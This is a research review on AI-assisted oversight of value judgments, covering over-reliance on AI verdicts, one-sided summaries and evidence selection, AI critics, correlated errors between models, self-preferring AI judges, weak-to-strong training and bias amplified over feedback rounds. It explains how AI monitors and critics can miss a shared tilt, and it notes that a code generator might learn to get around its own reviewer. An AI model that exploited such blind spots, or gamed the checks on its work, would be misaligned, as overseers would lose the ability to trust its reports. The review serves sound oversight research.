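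Showing raters the assistant's evidence but not its verdict raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right. It did no harm when the verdict was wrong, as raters scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did best when the assistant was right, at 86%, but their overall accuracy implies that they were right only about 45% of the time when it was wrong. This is *over-reliance*, which means judging worse with the assistant than without it when the assistant is wrong. The gain and the loss nearly canceled out, so an average alone would have suggested that this form of help made little difference.

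Showing raters a verdict by itself did no statistically clear harm, but showing it with a confidence score did. This is surprising because raters could see that every confidence score on these sentences was low. Paying raters a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance. Search results without selected quotations neither helped nor hurt, and nor did a pair of reports supporting opposite verdicts. Raters may have ignored these versions, particularly the paired reports, which contained twice as much text as any other version.

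### Dividing the cases between AI and people

A developer can also accept the assistant's verdict when the assistant is confident and ask people to judge the rest. Jain and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3% when the people worked alone, and to 91.3% when they had the evidence.

The last figure probably overstates how much the evidence helped. Some raters in that extra round had practice from earlier rounds, and the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the result. In a later round, the accuracy of unassisted raters on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Dividing the cases then gave 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with the evidence, a negligible difference. Showing these practiced raters the full report, with verdicts and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to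 70.0%. A company that tested its assistant only once, on new reviewers, would miss such a change.

The division also determines which errors people can catch. At 91.3% accuracy, about 167 of the 1,918 labels are still wrong. Roughly 125 of those are in the 1,638 sentences that no person checked, because the assistant was confident about them.

If the assistant has a tilt, routing cases by its confidence would keep people away from the cases where the tilt does the most damage. Its confidence measures how often repeated runs of the same model agree. A random slip changes from run to run and lowers the confidence, but a tilt pushes every run the same way. For example, a summarizer that tends to play down family pressure will probably give it half a sentence in all fifty runs, so its confidence will stay high.

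For factual questions, Jain and colleagues could use an answer key to check that higher confidence meant higher accuracy. They note that there may be no good way to obtain such a key for moral questions. They also argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences, which is a reason to give people more of the value judgments, including ones where the assistant is confident.

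### Choosing evidence is also a judgment

Showing quotations without a verdict looks like the safest form of help, but someone still has to choose the quotations. A program checked that each one appeared word for word in a search result, which rules out invented quotations but doesn't ensure a representative selection.

The experiment could not have detected a tilt that affected only which evidence the assistant selected. Jain and colleagues classed the assistant as right or wrong by its final verdict, even for raters who never saw a verdict. They acknowledge that the evidence may have been sound in many cases where the verdict was wrong, which could explain why seeing the evidence did no harm. So raters seem to cope well when an assistant collects reasonable evidence but draws the wrong conclusion from it. If the assistant reached the right verdict from lopsided evidence, any raters misled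 by that evidence would only make the benefit in the "assistant right" cases look a little smaller.

The best evidence that selection alone can change value-laden judgments comes from *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025). In this experiment, 2,004 American adults saw a mock page of search results about a disputed health topic, such as raw milk or fluoride in drinking water. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms. Everything in the summaries was already in the results.

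People who saw a summary of the benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and people who saw a summary of the harms rated it 0.40 points lower. Summaries of harms clearly shifted people's policy views and their own plans, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. People spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one, and trusted the two kinds of summary about equally.

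These shifts are modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and they came from completely one-sided summaries. A tilt that shortens one point to half a sentence would presumably have a smaller effect. The participants also couldn't click on the results to read more. But the opposing evidence was on the same page, whereas the reviewer in the lending example would have to open a forty-message conversation to find it. *First Impressions* (2026), which studies where summaries appear on a page, cites findings that people who saw AI summaries were less likely to click through to the sources and that AI summaries made polarized discussions look balanced.

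Human advisers can mislead in the same way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a single adviser argued for an assigned answer. When the adviser was human, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

### Questioning the assistant and checking its answers

People might avoid these problems if they could question the assistant or do their own research. The influential paper *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) found that people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than people alone or the model alone, and suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

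In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts and suggest a simpler possible explanation, that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for people who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people had sent no messages.

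Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and accepts the model's answer on the rest, and the model is right 70% of the time on any kind of question. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 79%, which is better than either alone, even though the person never catches a mistake by examining the model's reasoning. The advantage disappears once the model gets right every question the person can answer. If reviewers of advice worked the same way, they would apply their own views where these were firm and adopt the assistant's tilt in the close cases.

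The transcripts don't prove that people worked this way. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern. The pattern also didn't appear in a second task, about long stories that participants didn't have time to read in full. People with the model also beat the model alone on that task.

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on surgery and one on Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time by itself. Those who only talked with it were right 69% of the time, clearly worse than if they had copied its answers. Those who first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time, which was not clearly different from the model's score.

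*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer version of the paper, reports that the two-sided arguments did improve accuracy when the model's own answer was wrong, though this analysis was exploratory. It also examines 72 conversations in which people gave the right answer although the model had originally given the wrong one. In 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people drew out contradictory statements, pieced the answer together by asking in different ways, or both. According to the paper, looking for contradictions would not work on a model that is wrong but consistent, as a summarizer with a tilt could easily be.

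For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers, who worked through 48 questions on the same four subjects over several weeks. For each question, they recorded a first guess and read GPT-4's answer, knowing it was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half also received questions GPT-4 wrote to guide their research.

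The group with the guiding questions was right 73% of the time, the other group 74%, and GPT-4 itself 75%. After roughly 16 hours of research each, people were no more accurate than if they had copied every GPT-4 answer.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But participants often said they believed the AI because they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that fits what one already believes. Recording a guess beforehand didn't prevent it, perhaps because people knew so little about the subjects that they had no reason to defend their guesses.

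The guiding questions didn't help because many of them were misleading. GPT-4 had written both the answers and the guiding questions for checking them. For the 12 questions it had answered incorrectly, experts thought only 39% of its guiding questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. In the first wave of participants, those with the guiding questions did slightly worse than those without them. That difference disappeared in the second wave, which had revised instructions and a bonus for each correct answer.

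Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods on questions with two possible answers, and they caution that the bias may be weaker with better methods or with judges who know the field. GPT-4 is also an old model now. A newer one would make fewer mistakes on such questions, but people would then have even more reason to defer to it.

Evidence helped the DeepMind raters, but 20 minutes of research didn't help the freelancers, possibly because the raters saw quotations without a verdict, whereas the freelancers started with an answer they could try to confirm. But the tasks also differed in difficulty. Looking up whether phosphorus feeds algae is easier than judging a sentence in Lojban, so comparing the two experiments can't show how much seeing an answer first mattered.

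Hearing an opposing case may protect people from errors better than consulting a single adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two AI models, but did not improve after they talked with one AI adviser.

### Critiques

Critiques can help a reviewer. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), evaluators found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read AI-written critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), people preferred a model's critiques of AI-written code to human ones in 63% of cases. The model sometimes invented bugs, but people working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

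Critics have improved quickly since then. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 open-source software changes that had introduced bugs. The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug within its first five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the change went in, and 64.2% of those people found only afterward. Catching nearly two-thirds of the bugs that people had missed is a large benefit, but the lower rate suggests that some bugs are hard for both people and AI to see. The AI reviewers were also more likely to miss less severe bugs, which is discouraging if we hope a critic will notice a slight value tilt.

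A critique also affects where people look. In an experiment with 29 developers, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found that reviewers who started from an AI review kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly examined the places it pointed to. Reviewers working alone commented on a much wider range of places. The AI review didn't help people find more serious problems. If a critic never mentions condescension, a reviewer who follows it may look for it less than they would have without help.

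People who read the same critique may also make more similar judgments, as happened with the suggested themes in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial, too small to establish much, in which four people rated one scientific paper from the same AI critique. They gave it scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

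Even a well-designed critic has to leave things out. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's code reviewer, which was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025. They deliberately let it miss more real problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making, on their account, if the following value is positive:

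P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment counts as a loss of 1 unit, a false alarm adds a loss of 2, and the critic is 70% sure it has found a fault. If fixing the fault would prevent 20 units of damage, the comment's expected value is 0.7 × 20 − 1 − 0.3 × 2, or 12.4. If fixing it would prevent only 2 units, the expected value is 0.7 × 2 − 1 − 0.3 × 2, or −0.2, and the critic should not comment. That is sensible for a single case, but if the small fault recurs in 10,000 conversations, it does 20,000 units of damage and the critic never mentions it. A critic that reviews one case at a time will therefore tend to pass over a tilt even if it recognizes every instance.

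Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat an AI code review without comments as a guarantee of safety. Code authors made changes after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which shows that many were useful. That figure doesn't measure how many problems the reviewer left unreported. The code generator and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so the team watches for signs that the generator has learned to get around its own checks, and has found none so far.

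Researchers who test critics need to check the reasons as well as the verdicts, since a person or a model can reject a flawed answer for a fault it doesn't have. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides long solutions for this purpose in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, in which experts have marked the errors. An equivalent for values would need people to agree on where a piece of advice went wrong.

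### What each form can hide

| Form of help | How a tilt can enter | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Close cases tend to go one way | Judge some cases before seeing the verdict |
| Critique | The critic leaves out one kind of fault | Search for faults in cases the critic passed |
| Summary | One kind of fact gets too little space | Read the original |
| Selected evidence | The quotations are real but unrepresentative | Read some of what the assistant left out |

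Showing people evidence without a verdict has the best experimental support for limiting factual errors, at least with inexperienced raters. Its advantage is less certain for a tilt in values, because the experiments measured how people respond to wrong conclusions, and a tilted selection of accurate quotations contains none. Verdicts influence people more openly and are in some ways easier to check. A developer can collect thousands of them, compare them with unassisted judgments of the same cases and see which way they lean, whereas a selection of quotations has no stated conclusion to compare.

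A developer could keep most of the benefit by having the assistant link each quotation to its place in the record and by adding some passages that a program picks at random. Suppose the assistant selects six of the forty messages in the lending conversation and leaves out the three about the brother's pressure. A reviewer who also reads five of the 34 omitted messages, picked at random, has a 39% chance of seeing at least one of the three. If he reads ten, the chance is 66%. He would still miss the pressure in many conversations, but after reviewing a few dozen he would probably notice that the assistant kept leaving out the same kind of message.

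## Whether the assistant shares the mistakes of the model it reviews

Messages picked at random can expose a tilted summary because the assistant's tilt doesn't affect which ones are picked. Another AI model could do the same job with less effort, but only if its mistakes differ from those of the model under review. If the chatbot in the lending example gives family pressure too little weight, an assistant that weighs it properly will show the reviewer what the advice ignored. An assistant with the same tilt will make the advice look sound.

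*Shared errors* are mistakes that two models, or a model and a person, make on the same cases more often than would happen by chance. Bowkis and colleagues expect them among AI agents, partly because the agents share training. In the simple model, the corresponding quantity for a tilt is s. Researchers have mostly measured shared errors on questions with right answers, not on values.

### Correcting for chance

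Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of cases and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. That makes 82% of cases on which they are both right or both wrong. Suppose a test finds 91% instead. Agreement could exceed chance by at most 18 points and actually exceeds it by 9, which is half of the possible excess:

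(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

If two models are each 90% accurate, a score of 0.5 on this measure, called error consistency, means that they agree on 91% of cases and are both wrong on 5.5%. An assistant with this score is therefore wrong on 55% of the cases that the model under review gets wrong. An equally accurate assistant with unrelated mistakes would be a better reviewer, because it would be wrong on only 10% of those cases. A developer who compared the two assistants by accuracy alone would see no difference.

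Some of the excess agreement can arise because some questions are harder for both models, not because the models are similar. Suppose both models always get the easier half of the questions right, each gets 80% of the harder half right, and their mistakes on that half are unrelated. Each is still 90% accurate overall, but they agree on 84% of cases, which gives a score of 0.11.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues refine error consistency into a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). Error consistency records only whether each model was right, so two models that gave different wrong answers to every question would count as agreeing every time. CAPA takes into account which answer each model gave and the probability it assigned to that answer.

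For each multiple-choice question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and adds the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Suppose one model gives two options 49% and 51%, while the other gives them 51% and 49%. Their top answers differ, but they would agree about half the time. If both models instead favor the same option, one with 99% and the other with 51%, they would also agree only about half the time, although a count of top answers would treat them as identical.

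The average of these sums over all questions is the observed agreement. Chance agreement is what we would expect from two unrelated models that put the same average probability on the right answers as the real ones and spread the rest evenly over the wrong answers. With averages of 90% and four options per question, chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 81.3%. CAPA is the excess of observed over chance agreement, divided by the largest possible excess, as before.

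In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) object that CAPA also counts agreement on right answers, whereas a second model is useful as a safeguard only when the first one fails. Their own metric excludes cases where both models are right and measures how often they give the same wrong answer.

### How similar the mistakes are

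Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models, and harder questions explained little of the trend.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend in two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In the collection with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. They agreed on the wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 2.2 points more often when they came from the same company. In the other collection, with 349 models, a shared company added 6.6 points and higher accuracy added 5.0.

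Two models can share more errors than random picking would predict because some wrong answers tempt almost everyone. Tieman and Markou estimated how tempting each wrong answer was from the answers of other models. They tested 38 models, some as recent as GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks, and pairs still shared errors more often than these estimates predicted. They also measured how similarly two models write by checking how much space a compression program saves when it compresses their replies together. The excess of shared errors was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the least similar. Differences in what the replies meant had almost no effect on the excess.

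Studies of numerical estimates come a little closer to measuring a shared tilt, because they show whether models err in the same direction. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' rough estimates of unknown quantities. At that correlation, answers from 30 models would be equivalent to about 1.65 independent answers, using the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of answers and r is their correlation.

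Newer models also seem to share weaknesses in predicting human judgment. *CogGym* (2026) compares models with people in psychology experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do badly in the same experiments, and both models' judgments were more confident and less varied than people's.

Other results are weaker. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. Two of the three shared clearly more of GPT-4.1's wrong answers than would be expected by chance. The result for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three, was not statistically significant. But it was based on only 12 questions that both models got wrong, far too few to suggest that the trend is reversing.

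In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as might happen if the questions required knowledge that some models lacked. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, due mostly to one small model, and little remained without it. Ali didn't test whether pairs of models choose the same wrong answer, but letter preferences could inflate the other measurements, because two models that both pick option C when they guess will share wrong answers without sharing any belief.

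Flawed answer keys could do the same, and they would matter more for better models. If the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions, those 30 could make up at most 6% of the errors of a model marked wrong on 500 questions, but up to 30% for a model marked wrong on 100. Some of the apparent convergence among capable models may therefore come from right answers being marked wrong. Something similar could happen with values if tired reviewers supply the key.

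### How AI judges treat similar models

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, since accurate models resemble a good judge and also earn higher scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained significant for all nine judges. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice questions (51% to 41%).

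A judge can produce this result without any favoritism. Suppose it marks an answer right whenever the answer matches its own, and its own answers are wrong on 20 of 100 questions. Two models each get 70 questions right. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, the first model gives the judge's wrong answer 15 times and the right answer five times, so the judge marks 80 of its 100 answers right. The second gives the judge's wrong answer five times and the right answer 15 times, so the judge marks only 60 right.

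Kim and colleagues found that judges that grade this way overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. When a developer uses an older model to review a stronger new one, the older model will therefore mark down correct answers to questions it would have got wrong itself. If this carries over to values, an assistant with a tilt could penalize a new model for no longer having that tilt.

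Judges may also favor their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four open-weight families compared one another's answers in 9,312 judgments, with no model judging its own answers. To separate family preference from answer quality, the study compared how each family's answers did with its own judge and with the other three judges. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The wording of same-family answers was also more predictable to the judges, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, so much of the preference may be for familiar text. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports a family preference in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral judges.

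*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models can judge an action more leniently when the conversation frames it as their own. The steps an AI claims to have taken can also shift an AI judge's threshold for accepting its work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that longer accounts of those steps made some judges reject correct work more often.

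### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Similarity also affects what one model can learn from another's judgments. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. This setup stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and found that the stronger model usually became more accurate than its supervisor. In one experiment, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy labeled pictures for a newer model that could reach 74.9% with correct labels. The newer model reached 64.2%, about 42% of the way from 56.6% to 74.9%.

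The student can do this because it already contains a lot of information about the subject. The labels indicate what the task is, and the student doesn't easily reproduce the supervisor's peculiar mistakes. Larger students reproduced fewer of those mistakes than smaller ones.

Goel and colleagues repeated the training with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Gains were larger where supervisor and student differed more, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. On average, students rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% that supervisors scored after training on the tasks. Students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, so they must have relied on what they already knew. They also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that only the supervisor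 had got right, and for those they must have learned from the supervisor.

These results partly support the optimistic view. A model does not necessarily copy every mistake in the corrections it is trained on, and a more capable model may copy fewer. If reviewers' mistakes act like noise in training, the model could end up closer to the intended values than the reviews were.

When the student and supervisor share a tilt, there is no such difference. In the cases the tilt affects, the supervisor's labels match what the student would have said anyway, so the student learns nothing new from them, and it has no better answer of its own to fall back on.

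Even a student without the tilt may learn it if the supervisor's errors are easy to predict. Burns and colleagues found that labels with the same accuracy could produce very different students. Random errors did little damage, but when the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, making it easy to copy, the student recovered only about 0.2% of the gap, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. A model closely related to the assistant could probably predict the assistant's tilt almost as easily.

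Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical version of this point for a simple class of learners. The student inherits any supervisor error it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average error, but one leaves the student with twice as much error as the other. A language model can represent a habit of playing down family pressure, so it may not filter that habit out.

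Weak-to-strong training also did poorly on the task closest to values, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. On other language tasks, Burns and colleagues got much better results by training students to favor their own confident answers over the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, typical recovery rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. This method would help if the student's values were better than its supervisor's, but it would also preserve a tilt the student already had.

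The mix of cases also affects whether a student surpasses its supervisor. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied supervisors trained on unbalanced data, such as pictures in which cows nearly always stand in pastures and camels in deserts. With enough labels, the student still surpassed the supervisor if unusual cases were as common in the new data as in the supervisor's training data. If their frequency differed, the student could fail to do so even with unlimited labels. An assistant trained on conversations where family pressure was rare might therefore be a poor source of labels for conversations where it is common.

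### Using another developer's model

An assistant from another developer won't favor a model from its own family, but it may still share many of the reviewed model's mistakes, because developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike in their errors than models from different families. A different kind of model may help more. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) finds that RoBERTa, an older model that researchers train to sort texts into categories, shares fewer errors with text-generating models than they share with one another, though the overlap is still more than twice what chance would produce.

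The evidence on values is thinner and mixed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model keeps the leanings of the language model it is built on. Reward models scored one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love". The difference appeared even when both kinds had learned from the same human preferences. Scoring one-word answers is very different from reviewing advice, but a Gemma-based assistant might well notice a neglected relationship that a Llama-based one would miss.

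Models from several developers share other leans. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares 840 answers to personal dilemmas with survey data from ten countries. Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all leaned toward individualism, which could easily affect how much weight a model gives to family. Claude and GPT-5.4 leaned by almost exactly the same amount and Gemini by somewhat less, so a Claude assistant would probably not reveal this lean in GPT-5.4. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) also finds that models from different developers have similar leanings on matters of opinion, though leanings are more similar within a model family.

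Adding more assistants doesn't solve the problem. Li and Cai show that disagreements among supervisors provide no information about an error they all share. If three assistants rate the seriousness of the family pressure at 3, 4 and 5 out of 10, the differences between them are the same whether the intended rating is 4 or 7. When two assistants disagree, at least one is wrong, so a person should look at the case. But people should also read some of the cases on which the assistants agree, because most of the damage from a shared tilt will be in those.

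## What happens over repeated rounds of feedback

If two assistants share a tilt, the judgments they help people make can pass it on to the next models, which developers may use to build the next assistants. Researchers have to follow the tilt through several rounds of this loop to learn whether it grows, fades or levels off, and few have done so with real people. Most of what is known comes from mathematics, simulations and experiments that cover only part of the loop.

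### A tilt that comes with quality

A tilt that tends to appear in better answers can grow even if no reviewer favors it. For example, a chatbot's clearest answers might include a little less about family pressure, because leaving out a complication makes an answer easier to follow.

Suppose developers generate 16 answers to each request, keep the best one and train the next model to answer like the ones they kept. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 16 answers is on average about 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical one. If the correlation between tilt and quality is 0.1, the kept answers have on average about 0.18 standard deviations more tilt than a typical answer (0.1 × 1.77). Ten rounds add about 1.8 standard deviations if the correlation and the spread of answers stay the same. If 5% of answers exceeded some level of tilt at the start, 7% would exceed it after one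 round and 55% after ten.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an exact formula for one round of such selection, which applies to any trait an answer can have:

change in the trait's average = N × Cov(trait, U^(N − 1))

Here N is the number of answers to choose from, and U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the given one. The covariance is positive when the trait is more common among high-scoring answers. With N = 16, selection makes an answer at the 99th percentile about 14 times as common as before, and an answer at the median about 2,000 times rarer. The effect on the tilt therefore depends on how common it is among the highest-scoring answers, whatever the raters' reasons for preferring them.

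Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee confirmed experimentally in *Alignment Tampering* that training on preferences can amplify many kinds of bias in this way.

The growth over ten rounds depends on assumptions that may fail. A later model might learn to write clearly without the omission, which would weaken the correlation. Selection also requires answers to differ. Shapira and colleagues show that for a trait an answer either has or lacks, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that have it. Growth therefore slows once nearly every answer has the trait, which is too late to prevent the harm.

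### People learning from a model that learned from people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how people and AI influence each other. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% of the sets as more sad.

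A new group of 50 people then judged sets of faces and saw the network's answer after giving their own. Before they had seen any of the network's answers, they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials, the answers they gave before seeing the network's were "sad" 61% of the time. They had learned the bias and were applying it to new faces. When people replaced the network in the middle of the chain, the bias didn't grow.

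The network exaggerated the bias because its training labels were noisy. Glickman and Sharot first trained it on accurate labels with a three-point lean toward "sad", and it learned a three-point lean. When they trained it on random labels with the same lean, it called every set sad. Random labels contain no information about the faces, so the best guess was always the more common label, as in Taori and Hashimoto's health worker example. This is worrying for value judgments, because reviewers disagree most on close cases, which are the ones a tilt affects.

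In a second experiment, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. One algorithm overestimated the share by about 25 percentage points, and people who worked with it for five blocks came to overestimate it by 5 points on their own. In the main version of the experiment, people thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

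The third experiment is more relevant to values. People picked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, then saw images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men, and picked again. They chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% after. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead didn't change significantly.

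These results cover only one round of feedback. Glickman and Sharot never retrained the network on the second group's answers, so nobody knows what a second network would have done. The second group ended up less biased than the network but more biased than the first group. If their labels were as noisy as the first group's, the next network would probably have exaggerated the bias again. The researchers also leave open how long the learned bias lasts.

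### When each learner learns only from the last

An older theorem, from research on how languages change, covers many rounds. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, consider a chain of learners. The first hears some sentences, infers which language produced them and speaks to the second, who does the same for the third. Each learner starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives to each possible language before hearing anything, and updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. In the long run, the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, regardless of what the first learner heard.

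Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and every learner gives A a prior probability of 70%. The first learner hears one signal from an original speaker who uses B, and each later learner hears one signal from the learner before. A signal fits its speaker's language 80% of the time. The first learner ends up with A 48% of the time, the second 63%, the third 68% and the fourth 69%. The percentage rises toward 70% because the prior affects every learner, while only the first hears the original speaker.

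The theorem applies only when all learners have the same prior and know how the signals arise. Each must learn only from the learner before it and choose a language at random in proportion to the updated probabilities. The chain must also be able to get from any language to any other, so that no language becomes permanent once adopted, and it must not fall into a fixed cycle.

If learners always choose the most probable language instead, the result also depends on how informative the signals are. In the example, suppose the signals fit the speaker's language only 60% of the time. A learner who starts with a 70% prior for A and hears a signal for B still gives A a probability of 61%, so everyone chooses A whatever they hear.

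An AI model that learns only from judgments its predecessor helped to shape is in a similar position. The shared prior would be the leanings the models bring from earlier training. But no one has shown that language models or reviewers learn the way the theorem requires, so the theorem is only an analogy here.

Developers can most easily break the condition that no fresh evidence enters the chain. If each learner in the example has an even chance of hearing the original speaker instead of the previous learner, the chance of choosing A levels off at 57% instead of 70%. If all of them heard the original speaker, it would be 48%, since one signal is weak evidence against a strong prior. Fresh evidence for half the learners therefore removes more than half of the distortion that the chain adds, but it doesn't reduce the prior's effect on a learner who hears the original speaker directly.

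### Beliefs that come back as evidence

Even fresh evidence can fail to correct a belief if people count their own beliefs twice, as in the model of Qiu and colleagues. In that model, each round trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old beliefs by the number of people times the trust in each direction. Old beliefs gain weight if this product is above 1. If it is 1.1, a belief from the beginning has more than 100 times its original weight after 50 round trips, and new measurements can't outweigh it. If it is 0.9, the belief has less than 1% of its original weight left.

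A larger group doesn't automatically cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member less as a group grows, so a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends.

They also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an expert who read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, and each simulated person then revised their view. On all four topics, opinions lost most of their variety and gathered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, they averaged about the middle at first and ended around 0.9.

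These simulated people were all copies of one model, so some of the agreement may come from that model's leanings. They also received no new facts about the topics. Real people would have other sources of information and be more stubborn.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They extracted the concepts people wrote about, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. For concepts to do with morality, politics or religion, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a new GPT version. One would expect this if each version had learned from people influenced by the previous version.

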